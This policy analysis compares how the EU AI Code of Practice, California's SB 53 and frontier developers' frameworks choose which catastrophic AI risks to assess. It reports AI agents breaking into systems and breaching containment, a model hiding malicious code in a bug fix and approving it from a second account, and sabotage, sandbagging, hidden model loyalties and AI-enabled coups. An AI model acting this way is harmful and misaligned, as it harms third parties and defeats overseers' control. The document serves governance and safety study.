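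Nearly all of a developer's duties for a given risk depend on the first row. Suppose that employers use a model to rank job applicants and it systematically ranks women lower. Non-discrimination is one of the appendix's examples, so the developer should consider whether this is a systemic risk. It might conclude that far weaker models rank women just as unfairly, and so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It would then have to describe its search for risks in the report to the AI Office, but would not have to develop scenarios, run tests or define tiers for discrimination. If it concluded instead that employers hand over these decisions only because the newest models are so capable, it would have to do all of these.

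Other parts of the Act may still cover the harm. The Act classes employment as a "high-risk" use of AI, and the heaviest obligations for such uses apply from December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Those rules cover particular systems, such as the employer's ranking software, rather than the general-purpose models they are built on.

Incident reporting also extends beyond the four risks. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Signatories must also consider serious incidents and near misses when they next look for systemic risks, so a developer could add a harm it once left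 off its list after people have suffered it.

### The dispute over the list

The list of named risks originally included large-scale discrimination. The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, also named cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. In its comments on that draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, asked the drafters to expand the entry on discrimination. CDT (2024) also complained that the draft did not address invasions of privacy or sexually abusive content, despite clear evidence that general-purpose models pose systemic risks in both areas.

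CDT objected more broadly that the drafters were putting speculative risks ahead of existing ones, based on uncertain predictions about how catastrophic the speculative risks might be. It asked them to weigh probability and severity explicitly. Hugging Face, which has many small developers among its users, made a similar request. Its *Policy Thoughts in the EU AI Act Implementation* called for more attention to immediate large-scale risks and to solutions supported by evidence, and raised concerns about the burden on smaller developers.

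The drafters instead cut the compulsory list to the present four risks in the third draft, of March 2025. Automated AI research no longer had its own entry, and discrimination had moved to an appendix of risks that developers could choose to consider. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that recital 110 names bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, yet none of them was on the compulsory list. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, objected that protections against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had become voluntary too. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticised the drafters for enshrining two of the categories of systemic risk it considered most problematic while weakening transparency requirements overall.

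The most authoritative objection came from people who had negotiated the Act. In March 2025, five sitting members of the European Parliament from different parties wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Two former members and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states, also signed the letter. They said they had never meant to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy optional. Their examples of these risks included a developer adopting extreme political positions or making it easier for foreign governments to interfere in elections. They also argued that a code of practice cannot lawfully narrow a statute, because only the legislature may settle a law's essential rules.

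The negotiators thought the drafters had confused the question of which models the law covers, which depends partly on capabilities, with the question of which risks the developer of a covered model must assess. In their reading, once a model is covered, its developer must assess all its risks to health, safety, security, rights and society, without further testing whether each risk is significant enough. They compared this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the largest online platforms must assess a broad set of risks once the Commission has designated them.

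The drafters relied on a different part of the same definition. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups wrote that systemic risk is, at its core, specific to capabilities at or beyond the current frontier. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it, and they asked the Commission to state clearly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier. On this view, a short list of risks limits a demanding procedure to dangers that only the most advanced models create, and leaves harms that ordinary models also cause to other laws.

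The wording of Article 3(65) supports the drafters' reading, since "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describes the risk itself and not just the model. The negotiators' reading makes those words nearly redundant. But the recital counts against the drafters, because the legislature named bias and privacy as examples of systemic risk and must have thought they could qualify. Specificity also does not fully explain why manipulation stayed on the list when discrimination was removed. Both risks depend heavily on how many people use a model, and less advanced models can also manipulate and discriminate. The best argument for the distinction is probably that a more capable model is likely to be more persuasive, but not necessarily more biased.

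CDT's objection about speculation is now a weaker reason to remove loss of control from the list, because loss of control is much better documented than it was in 2024. In one of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This evidence does not show that privacy or discrimination deserved less attention.

The final text gave the objectors part of what they wanted. Signatories must now use the formerly optional risks as examples in their search, and must estimate the probability and severity of every risk they identify. But they make the estimate only after a risk has passed the filter, so the filter can still exclude a common, well-documented harm before anyone estimates its probability or severity. An estimate can also be as loose as "moderate" or "unlikely, high impact".

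Under the Code, a signatory must also estimate, for every risk with tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier that its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other developers. These estimates would help a regulator anticipate a dangerous capability, but they would not show how likely a catastrophe is, because that also depends on attackers, safeguards and luck.

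### Who signed, and how enforcement began

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories to the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. The safety chapter has no practical effect for many smaller signatories because it covers only models with systemic risk.

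The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Days earlier, OpenAI had published an account of how its practices match the Code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

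When enforcement began, the Commission described the covered risks more broadly than the Code's list does. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks as an example of large-scale harm that developers must address. The announcement does not change anyone's duties, but it suggests that the AI Office may not accept a framework that omits fundamental rights.

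The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

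Later requests concentrated on one of the four risks. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Members of the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, shows that the panel's own work follows the same four-part list. The panel's first topics are cyber risk, CBRN, loss of control, harmful manipulation together with "socio-technical risks", and evaluation methods. The panel could interpret "socio-technical risks" to include discrimination or mental health.

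Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but left its core requirements alone. The package mostly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It also added AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images to the Act's list of prohibited practices. Campaigners had wanted these two harms, among others, on the Code's compulsory list. A ban suits them better in some ways, because it applies whether or not the harm is specific to the most advanced models.

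Signatories discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. At its July 2026 meeting, the office explained how data on the use of released models can inform risk assessments. The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which OpenAI and Google both have and which cover unsafe releases by competitors. The AI Office said that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

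Developers have a good deal of freedom even for the four specified risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that companies use different methods, baselines and formats for biological tests, so their results are hard to compare. It also found that most tests cover the public version of a model, and that companies test versions for trusted users, which may have weaker restrictions, less consistently. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they also want the Commission to be ready to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary,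 removal of a model from the market.

One possible check is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. In January 2027, the AI Office will hold a workshop on giving evaluators long-term, employee-like access to a developer's internal models, staff and documents. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks, among other questions, which systemic risks this method would assess best.

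## The reasons given for the lists, and how the lists have changed

Anthropic justifies its list of risks by expected damage, OpenAI requires each risk to meet five conditions, and Google names the areas where it thinks severe harm is most likely. None has published the probabilities a reader would need to check these choices. Changes to the lists since 2025 are more revealing than the stated reasons, because most followed a new legal duty or a problem with testing, and few followed new information about how likely a risk was.

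### Expected damage at Anthropic

Anthropic's current policy requires each risk report to explain how the company decides which catastrophic risks to assess. The first explanation is in an appendix to the February *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic looks first for threats whose potential damage is both high and likely. A footnote introduces expected damage, which is the *p* × *L* of the worked example added up over all possible harms. Anthropic sometimes estimates expected damage roughly and otherwise reasons informally about which threats would score highly.

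Anthropic also requires that AI clearly add to the risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create. The scenario must be credible in light of history, so Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or not very damaging, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would prepare it for others, and whether a threat would give enough early warning for people to respond.

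These last considerations bring Anthropic's rule close to credence-weighted selection, because they concern how much good a precaution would do. Suppose two dangers have the same expected damage, but one would begin with small, visible incidents. A developer could respond to those incidents and still prevent much of the damage, so it would gain less by preparing for that danger in advance. Anthropic also favors a short list because it thinks that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards than spreading its effort across many, and that some of those safeguards will work against other risks too.

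The February report contains one illustrative calculation, about sabotage by AI models. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. A catastrophe with probability *q* and loss *L* has an expected loss of *qL*, so raising its probability by half adds 0.5*qL*. Anthropic concludes that the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that from the catastrophes themselves, which puts sabotage among its top concerns.

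That conclusion assumes the sabotage succeeds. If the chance of successful sabotage is *s*, the added loss is only 0.5 × *s* × *qL*. At *s* = 10%, sabotage would matter a twentieth as much as the catastrophe, rather than half as much. Sabotage's place on the list therefore depends heavily on *s*, for which Anthropic gives no figure. Anthropic would consider such harm very unlikely if models were unreliable and people reviewed all their work, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight.

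The overall ratings are also in words. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them. A reader of the summary can't tell whether "very low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance per year or 1 in a million.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August still used the language of expected harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi explains that Anthropic breaks the risk from misaligned models into the probability that something happens, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that precautions fail to prevent. These are almost exactly *p*, *L* and 1 − *r*. thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because nobody knows how to measure the parts.

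thezvi also disputes a claim in the August report that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and argues that each is unlikely or that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. In thezvi's view, this would be good evidence about unlisted dangers only if Anthropic had not prepared for those eight in particular. A student who does well on questions seen in advance may still fail on new ones.

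### Five conditions at OpenAI

OpenAI adopted its eligibility filter in April 2025, as OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. In the framework itself, the company gives fairly exact meanings to the five conditions:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm in that area.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
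- **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's minimum for casualties or economic damage.
- **Net new:** people could not achieve the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can repair it afterwards.

Once a risk meets the conditions, its exact probability and size don't affect whether OpenAI tracks it. A barely plausible risk qualifies just as much as one that experts expect next year.

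Measurability differs from the other conditions because it depends on the state of OpenAI's tests as well as on the danger. There is a good argument for including it, since a capability threshold that nobody can test would be an empty promise and might divert effort from reducing a better-understood risk. But the condition also favours dangers researchers have already studied. A new kind of danger will usually lack good tests at first, which may be when a developer most needs to look for it.

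OpenAI partly addresses this by developing threat models and tests for its research categories, so that a risk in one of them can later move onto the main list.

The filter would be easier to check if OpenAI said which condition each excluded risk fails. It has done this reasonably clearly for nuclear weapons, where the difficulty is measuring the risk. But Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Meta, the two companies that publish such conditions, generally do not explain why the categories they exclude fail them.

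### Likelihood at Google, and the legislature's reasons

Google's framework covers areas where severe risks "may be most likely to arise". Google seems to have chosen these areas by likelihood, but only among routes to a severe outcome. It does not publish a ranking of these routes or explain how likely one must be to make the list. It may believe that manipulation, for which it has a threshold, is one of the most likely routes to severe harm, but it has not shown why.

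In the findings of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's legislature gave as its reason a concern that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks through malicious use or malfunction, such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Each of these examples has a counterpart in the act's list of conduct. The legislature did not assess whether any of them was more likely than the others or than the harms it left out.

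The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after his 2024 veto gave a fuller argument. It said that policymakers need not wait for a harm to occur, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. It also argued that doing nothing would have extremely bad consequences if the people who expect the most extreme risks are right, though it was unsure whether they are. This is close to the moderate kind of worst-case reasoning that Sunstein defends, and it suits a law like SB 53, whose main duties are to publish and report.

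In its final report, of June 2025, the group wrote that the evidence on AI helping novices with weapons and on loss of control had grown even since its draft in March. The group offered evidence that these dangers are real, but no estimate of their likelihood that could rank them above or below, say, large-scale fraud.

### Testing for numbers behind the words

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, carried out the most detailed check of what developers have written down. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and published quotations and reasons for each of the 780 results. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

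Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four areas of risk, and most did not explain why they chose those areas. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting why they left a risk out.

Cohere had the lowest overall score but the highest score, 75%, for giving priority to the most severe and probable risks, which is the criterion closest to credence weighting. It scored well because it assesses the likelihood and severity of potential harms and labels them from low to very high. NVIDIA's scoring system multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability". But Cohere labels broad harms rather than specific scenarios, and the researchers could not see a connection between NVIDIA's scores and any scenario.

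Cohere excluded radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because it considered studies of their likelihood methodologically immature. Under credence weighting, however, a poor estimate is a reason to use a wide range of probabilities. Excluding a risk for lack of a good estimate has the same effect as setting its probability to zero.

Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would accept, with only 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. For misuse, xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. This defines the severity of the harm but not its maximum acceptable probability. None of the twelve companies combined a severity with a maximum probability, and none described a process for setting the limit.

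These scores have limitations. The researchers assessed what companies had written, so a company with careful private estimates could score badly and one that ignores its own policy could score well. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 appendix on selection criteria, which might have raised the company's score for explaining its choices. The appendix would have raised its risk tolerance score less, because it sets no limit on risk.

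In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics, experts gave the kinds of estimates that credence weighting requires: a baseline, an estimate for more capable AI, and an estimate with safeguards in place. To decide whether to rank biological weapons above manipulation or cyberattacks, a company would need similar estimates for each and a common scale for the damage.

Companies may have begun to do some of this in private. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 document on legal compliance, says the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The document does not include the estimates, but making them is still a change from the 2025 conditions, which only required a risk to be plausible and severe.

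### Cyberattacks and Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one list in their own policy and another for use with governments. Anthropic's second list is in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for legislation published in June (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Risk | Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's proposal for law | OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI's legal document |
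|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | No | Research only | Named, but without specific tiers |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | No | Yes, but exploratory |
| Loss of control | Yes, as sabotage | Yes | Mostly research only | Yes, but mostly exploratory |
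| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control |

The oddest difference is over cyberattacks. In its proposal, Anthropic asks governments to make large developers test for four risks, including offensive cyber operations. It explains that the potential harm from each is severe, difficult to reverse, and plausibly something frontier AI could enable in the near term. These criteria closely resemble OpenAI's and differ from the expected-damage rule Anthropic described in February. If the proposal became law, Anthropic would have to publish an assessment of cyber risk at least every six months. Yet it did not add cyberattacks to the thresholds in its own policy when it revised the policy a month after the proposal.

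In its 2025 policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed further investigation but set no threshold for them. In the February 2026 appendix, it mentioned cyberattacks only as an example of other risks, which it works on through a team that monitors how people misuse its models.

The evidence of danger then became much stronger. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary, says hacking influenced the changes in that report most, even though hacking has no chapter or rating of its own there. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious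 code in a public software project by attaching it to a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to approve the change.

Anthropic responded by raising its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Credence weighting calls for this sort of revision. But Anthropic changed the rating of a risk already on the list and did not add a new one. The misalignment chapter covers models that cause harm on their own initiative, not a criminal who directs the same hacking skills at a hospital or a bank.

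Anthropic acted despite having no threshold. It kept Mythos 5 from general release because its pre-release tests showed that the model was a large advance in offensive hacking. It later offered the public Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader filters. thezvi expects companies in general to treat a model as over a threshold, even if it technically isn't, when it is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to catch. But thezvi also expects them to change a threshold, or find a way round it, when a model crosses it without seeming harmful. If so, the written list matters less than it appears to, and outsiders have less to rely on.

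thezvi calls it odd that Anthropic's policy leaves out cyberattacks, but says there is an understandable argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. This argument is thezvi's reconstruction, but it fits Anthropic's documents. Anthropic's policy covers the most extreme harms, while its proposal for legislation uses a definition in line with SB 53, which sets a much lower minimum for harm. A cyberattack on a payment network could easily meet the proposal's definition but fall short of the policy's standard. Anthropic's February criteria also count against including cyberattacks, because past attacks have been common but rarely deadly, and they usually give defenders some warning.

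Competition is a weaker explanation. A company might prefer a law that also binds its rivals over a voluntary commitment that binds only itself. But Anthropic's table includes recommendations for the whole industry that the company does not promise to follow alone, so it could have added a cyber row without making that promise. It had also accepted a commercial cost by restricting Mythos 5. The difference between the two definitions of catastrophe is therefore the best explanation, although it is less convincing now that models have attacked real targets without being told to.

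### How manipulation left and came back

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same April 2025 update that introduced the five conditions. It said it would instead address the risk through a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

The documents show that OpenAI changed its rule for selecting risk categories, and that persuasion did not qualify under the new rule. OpenAI cited no new evidence that persuasion had become less likely or less harmful. A complete lack of tests can't explain the removal, because OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 and several earlier models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the point at which the old framework would have barred release. If OpenAI was worried about competitors, it had a reason to remove a category that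 might soon have blocked a product, especially as neither Anthropic nor Google had a threshold for manipulation at the time. There is no direct evidence that this was its motive.

Google went in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI can manipulate people. The change also came two months after the final EU Code of Practice made manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. The research may have made it possible to write a threshold at all, but Google still calls the result exploratory. If Google had been waiting only for good measurements, it would probably have waited longer, so the Code may well have influenced the timing.

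OpenAI clearly went back to listing manipulation as a risk because of the law. In May 2026, it included manipulation among the four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's act and the EU Code. The four risks are the same as the Code's, and OpenAI's descriptions follow the Code closely. For loss of control, OpenAI combined the Code's reference to an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model with California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. OpenAI did not reverse its 2025 decision about its own framework, which still has no category for manipulation.

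For manipulation, the new category, OpenAI says only that its approach is exploratory and may change substantially, whereas it describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other risks. The EU Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, including manipulation. OpenAI's document is a public summary, so the full version it gives to regulators may contain more.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations. A test might show that a model writes persuasive messages, but the harm also depends on how many fake accounts someone controls and whether anyone reads their posts. The argument is weaker for a model that gradually changes the views of its own users, because the company's monitoring might not find anything that looks like a campaign.

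The history of manipulation also shows how authors borrow from one another. OpenAI's legal document follows the EU Code and SB 53, and credits METR with the original idea of a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic's proposal takes its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53. California's legislature, in turn, praised the frameworks that companies had already published. Agreement among the lists is therefore only weak evidence that they name the right risks, because their authors did not reach it independently.

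### When a risk is hard to measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to measurement problems in opposite ways. OpenAI reduced nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category because it could not fully study them. The law then required OpenAI to address these weapons, so its 2026 document renamed the category to include them. But the middle tier for CBRN weapons refers to known biological or chemical threats, and the top tier refers only to biological ones. The law did not give OpenAI a way to test for the nuclear and radiological danger, and OpenAI repeats its earlier explanation about classified knowledge and scarce materials and promises more research.

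Anthropic has also stopped naming nuclear weapons in its thresholds, but its appendix on selection criteria doesn't mention them. Anthropic could defend the change on the basis of expected damage, because a chatbot would add very little to the probability of a nuclear attack if the main obstacle is getting fissile material. But an attack could be enormously destructive, so this argument needs numbers, and Anthropic has not given any. Its proposal for legislation is narrower still, since it lists biological weapons but not chemical ones, again without explaining the difference.

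Difficulty of measurement led Anthropic to do more about sabotage. Under its policy before February 2026, it had to make a detailed case about the dangers of misaligned models only after a model crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold had become increasingly hard and required more subjective judgments than the company wanted. It therefore promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks after publishing the report for Claude Opus 4.6, it released a rewritten policy that gave misaligned systems their own threshold.

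OpenAI's criteria would have led to a different result. The company put two closely related dangers, deliberate underperformance on tests and attempts to undermine safeguards, in its research categories because they did not yet meet those criteria. It later included signs of both in the loss-of-control tiers of its legal document. OpenAI wrote that document before its agents broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face's systems, so those incidents can't explain the change. The EU Code can, because it requires companies to cover loss of control.

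## Harms, models and developers left outside

Researchers have described most of the harms that these rules miss, some in as much detail as a biological attack by a novice. The rules miss these harms because of how they define an incident, whose conduct they count, and how large a model and its developer must be for the rules to apply.

The scenarios that developers do test for are similar in how the harm comes about. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks by features such as whether one AI system or several cause the harm, whether the causes follow a linear sequence, and whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one. A biological weapon attack involves one system, a linear sequence and a direct effect. Chin observes that leading developers typically test for chemical, biological, radiological and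 nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Chin adds gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical risk, which combine the features differently.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling and without any attacker. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

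1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and choose what to read, and partly because these institutions need people. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content.
2. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at nearly all work, including management, administration and art.
3. Companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that switch, so most of them switch, even if their leaders have doubts.
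4. Institutions then need people less and have less reason to serve them. Votes and purchases also lose force, because people without wages can buy little and voters struggle to follow decisions that AI systems prepare.
5. These losses reinforce one another. Companies that run on AI grow rich and press for laws that suit them, for example, and people come to regard the change as normal.
6. Eventually people cannot reverse the process, even if nearly everyone wants to.

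Oil-rich states offer some support for the first and fourth steps, since governments that don't depend on taxpayers often give them less say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so established democratic institutions can sometimes survive when citizens lose economic leverage.

The main objection is that people would have to be strangely passive for this to happen. If AI systems do what their users want, people will have excellent advisers to warn them. They will also still own companies and hold votes, and they could tax the income from AI and share it out long before the sixth step. If the systems don't do what their users want, the problem is ordinary loss of control, which most of the rules already address in some form.

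Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition between owners can leave everyone worse off even if each AI system serves its owner faithfully. A company that follows its AI adviser's recommendation to keep human staff may lose customers to one that ignores such advice. Good information has not been enough to solve other problems of this kind, such as climate change. The objection does weaken the last step of the argument, though, because that step requires people to fail to coordinate permanently.

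California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's amended RAISE Act exclude the scenario on three separate grounds. It involves no single incident, no model evades anyone's control, and no one developer's model need make a material contribution. The scenario might meet some of OpenAI's five conditions, since the harm is severe and eventually irreversible, but nobody has a test that measures how much a particular model adds to it.

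The EU Code of Practice partly covers gradual disempowerment, because slow harm to society can still qualify as a systemic risk. But loss of control, which every signatory must include in its list of risks, concerns people's ability to direct a model, not their influence over institutions. A signatory would have to add gradual disempowerment to the list itself, and it might decide not to if it sees its model as only a small part of an economy-wide change.

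A capability threshold would probably do little about this danger anyway. Taxes on AI income, limits on automated decisions in government and rules for election campaigns would address steps 3 to 5 more directly, but no company's safety team can introduce them. In the earlier worked example's terms, *r* (the share of the loss that a rule prevents) is low for a safety framework but may be higher for other kinds of law.

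### Seizing power with obedient AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a danger that is almost the reverse of loss of control, because the AI systems obey. Its argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A general needs soldiers who follow orders, and a president who defies the courts needs officials who go along. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers would remove this check.

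A head of state or a company's chief executive might insist on AI systems that are loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone who controls training might also hide a loyalty in a model, which would behave normally until it received a signal. A government could then install the model in its armed forces without knowing about the hidden loyalty. Even without special loyalties, a few people might be the only ones with access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

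An AI-enabled coup is less speculative than most scenarios, because coups have happened many times and have often failed when too few people cooperated. It is much harder to estimate how much AI would raise the odds of a coup in a country with independent courts and a divided chain of command.

None of the three leading developers has a threshold for helping a small group take power. Anthropic comes closest by including rapid disruption to the global balance of power in its threshold for automated research. It recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The developer would need internal rules on use, and controls or monitoring that employees could not get around. Anthropic extends these restrictions to the company's chief executive.

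Under the present policy, these restrictions on insiders are safeguards that come with a threshold for the automation of research, and there is no separate threshold for seizing power. A model could be very useful to plotters before it could do the work of every researcher at Anthropic. A separate threshold would give the company a reason to test whether a model could replace the people whose refusal might stop a coup.

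The restrictions are also among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow unconditionally on its own. Its own plan is narrower. Anthropic intends to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, and for training data or methods that depart from the public document describing how its models should behave. The search might uncover an attempt to give a model a secret loyalty. It would work best if outsiders could see the results, since the chief executive might be involved.

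Many coups would fall outside SB 53. If an executive used obedient AI systems to forge orders and seize communications, and the government fell without bloodshed, the harm would probably be below the act's threshold. Even if 200 people died, the plotters' close direction of the models might count as "meaningful human oversight," which would exclude the attack. The act is more likely to cover a model with a hidden loyalty, because the model would be evading the control of its user, the government that installed it. The EU Code mentions concentration of power among its examples but leaves each signatory to decide whether it counts as a systemic risk.

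### Many agents at once

Developers mostly set thresholds for one model at a time, but their customers increasingly run AI agents in teams or have them deal with other people's agents. Chin points out that when several parties interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to a single agent.

A test of one agent could miss this kind of danger, because each agent may behave well alone. Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures can combine into a catastrophe in a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, even if each part seems to work as intended. For dangers involving several agents, Chin suggests mapping how the agents interact and writing threat models for the whole system.

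Kulveit and colleagues fear competition between faithful agents across a whole economy, but it could also do harm on a smaller scale. Overfishing is similar, since each boat gains by catching more until no fish are left.

Suppose hospitals in one region let AI agents from five developers buy their supplies. A drug runs short, every agent buys extra to protect its own hospital, and 80 patients elsewhere die without it. The deaths exceed SB 53's minimum, and a court might accept the shortage as a single incident. But buying medicine is not a crime, and every agent did what its user wanted, so nothing they did is on the act's list of covered conduct. Each developer could also argue that its model made little difference.

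The EU Code again goes further, because its sources of systemic risk include models colluding, conflicting or failing to coordinate with each other. Signatories therefore have a reason to consider the hospital case, but they would struggle to test for it because they usually cannot run a new model alongside competitors' unreleased ones.

### Harms too small to count one at a time

Rare faults in a widely used product can do as much damage as a terrorist attack would on average. If a chatbot has 500 million users and a fault leads to the death of one in 10 million each year, 50 people die every year. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 50,000 people also means 50 expected deaths a year. SB 53 covers the attack if a model gives expert help with the weapon, but it probably doesn't cover the fault, because the deaths come from separate conversations.

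Precautions may also work better against the fault. A company can study each death, change the model and see whether the deaths stop. This is also the best argument for leaving such harms out of rules on catastrophe, because the company, courts and regulators can all learn from early cases, but they may not get a second chance after an epidemic.

The leading companies' frameworks leave these harms to other policies. Anthropic, for instance, assigns concerns outside its scaling policy to its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI's minimum of thousands of deaths or grave injuries would exclude the fault in the example for decades, unless OpenAI counted the deaths together. Under the EU Code, signatories should at least consider public mental health when they look for systemic risks.

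### Models below the computing threshold

A law can also miss a listed harm because the model that causes it was trained with too little computation. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Anthropic used (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, 2026).

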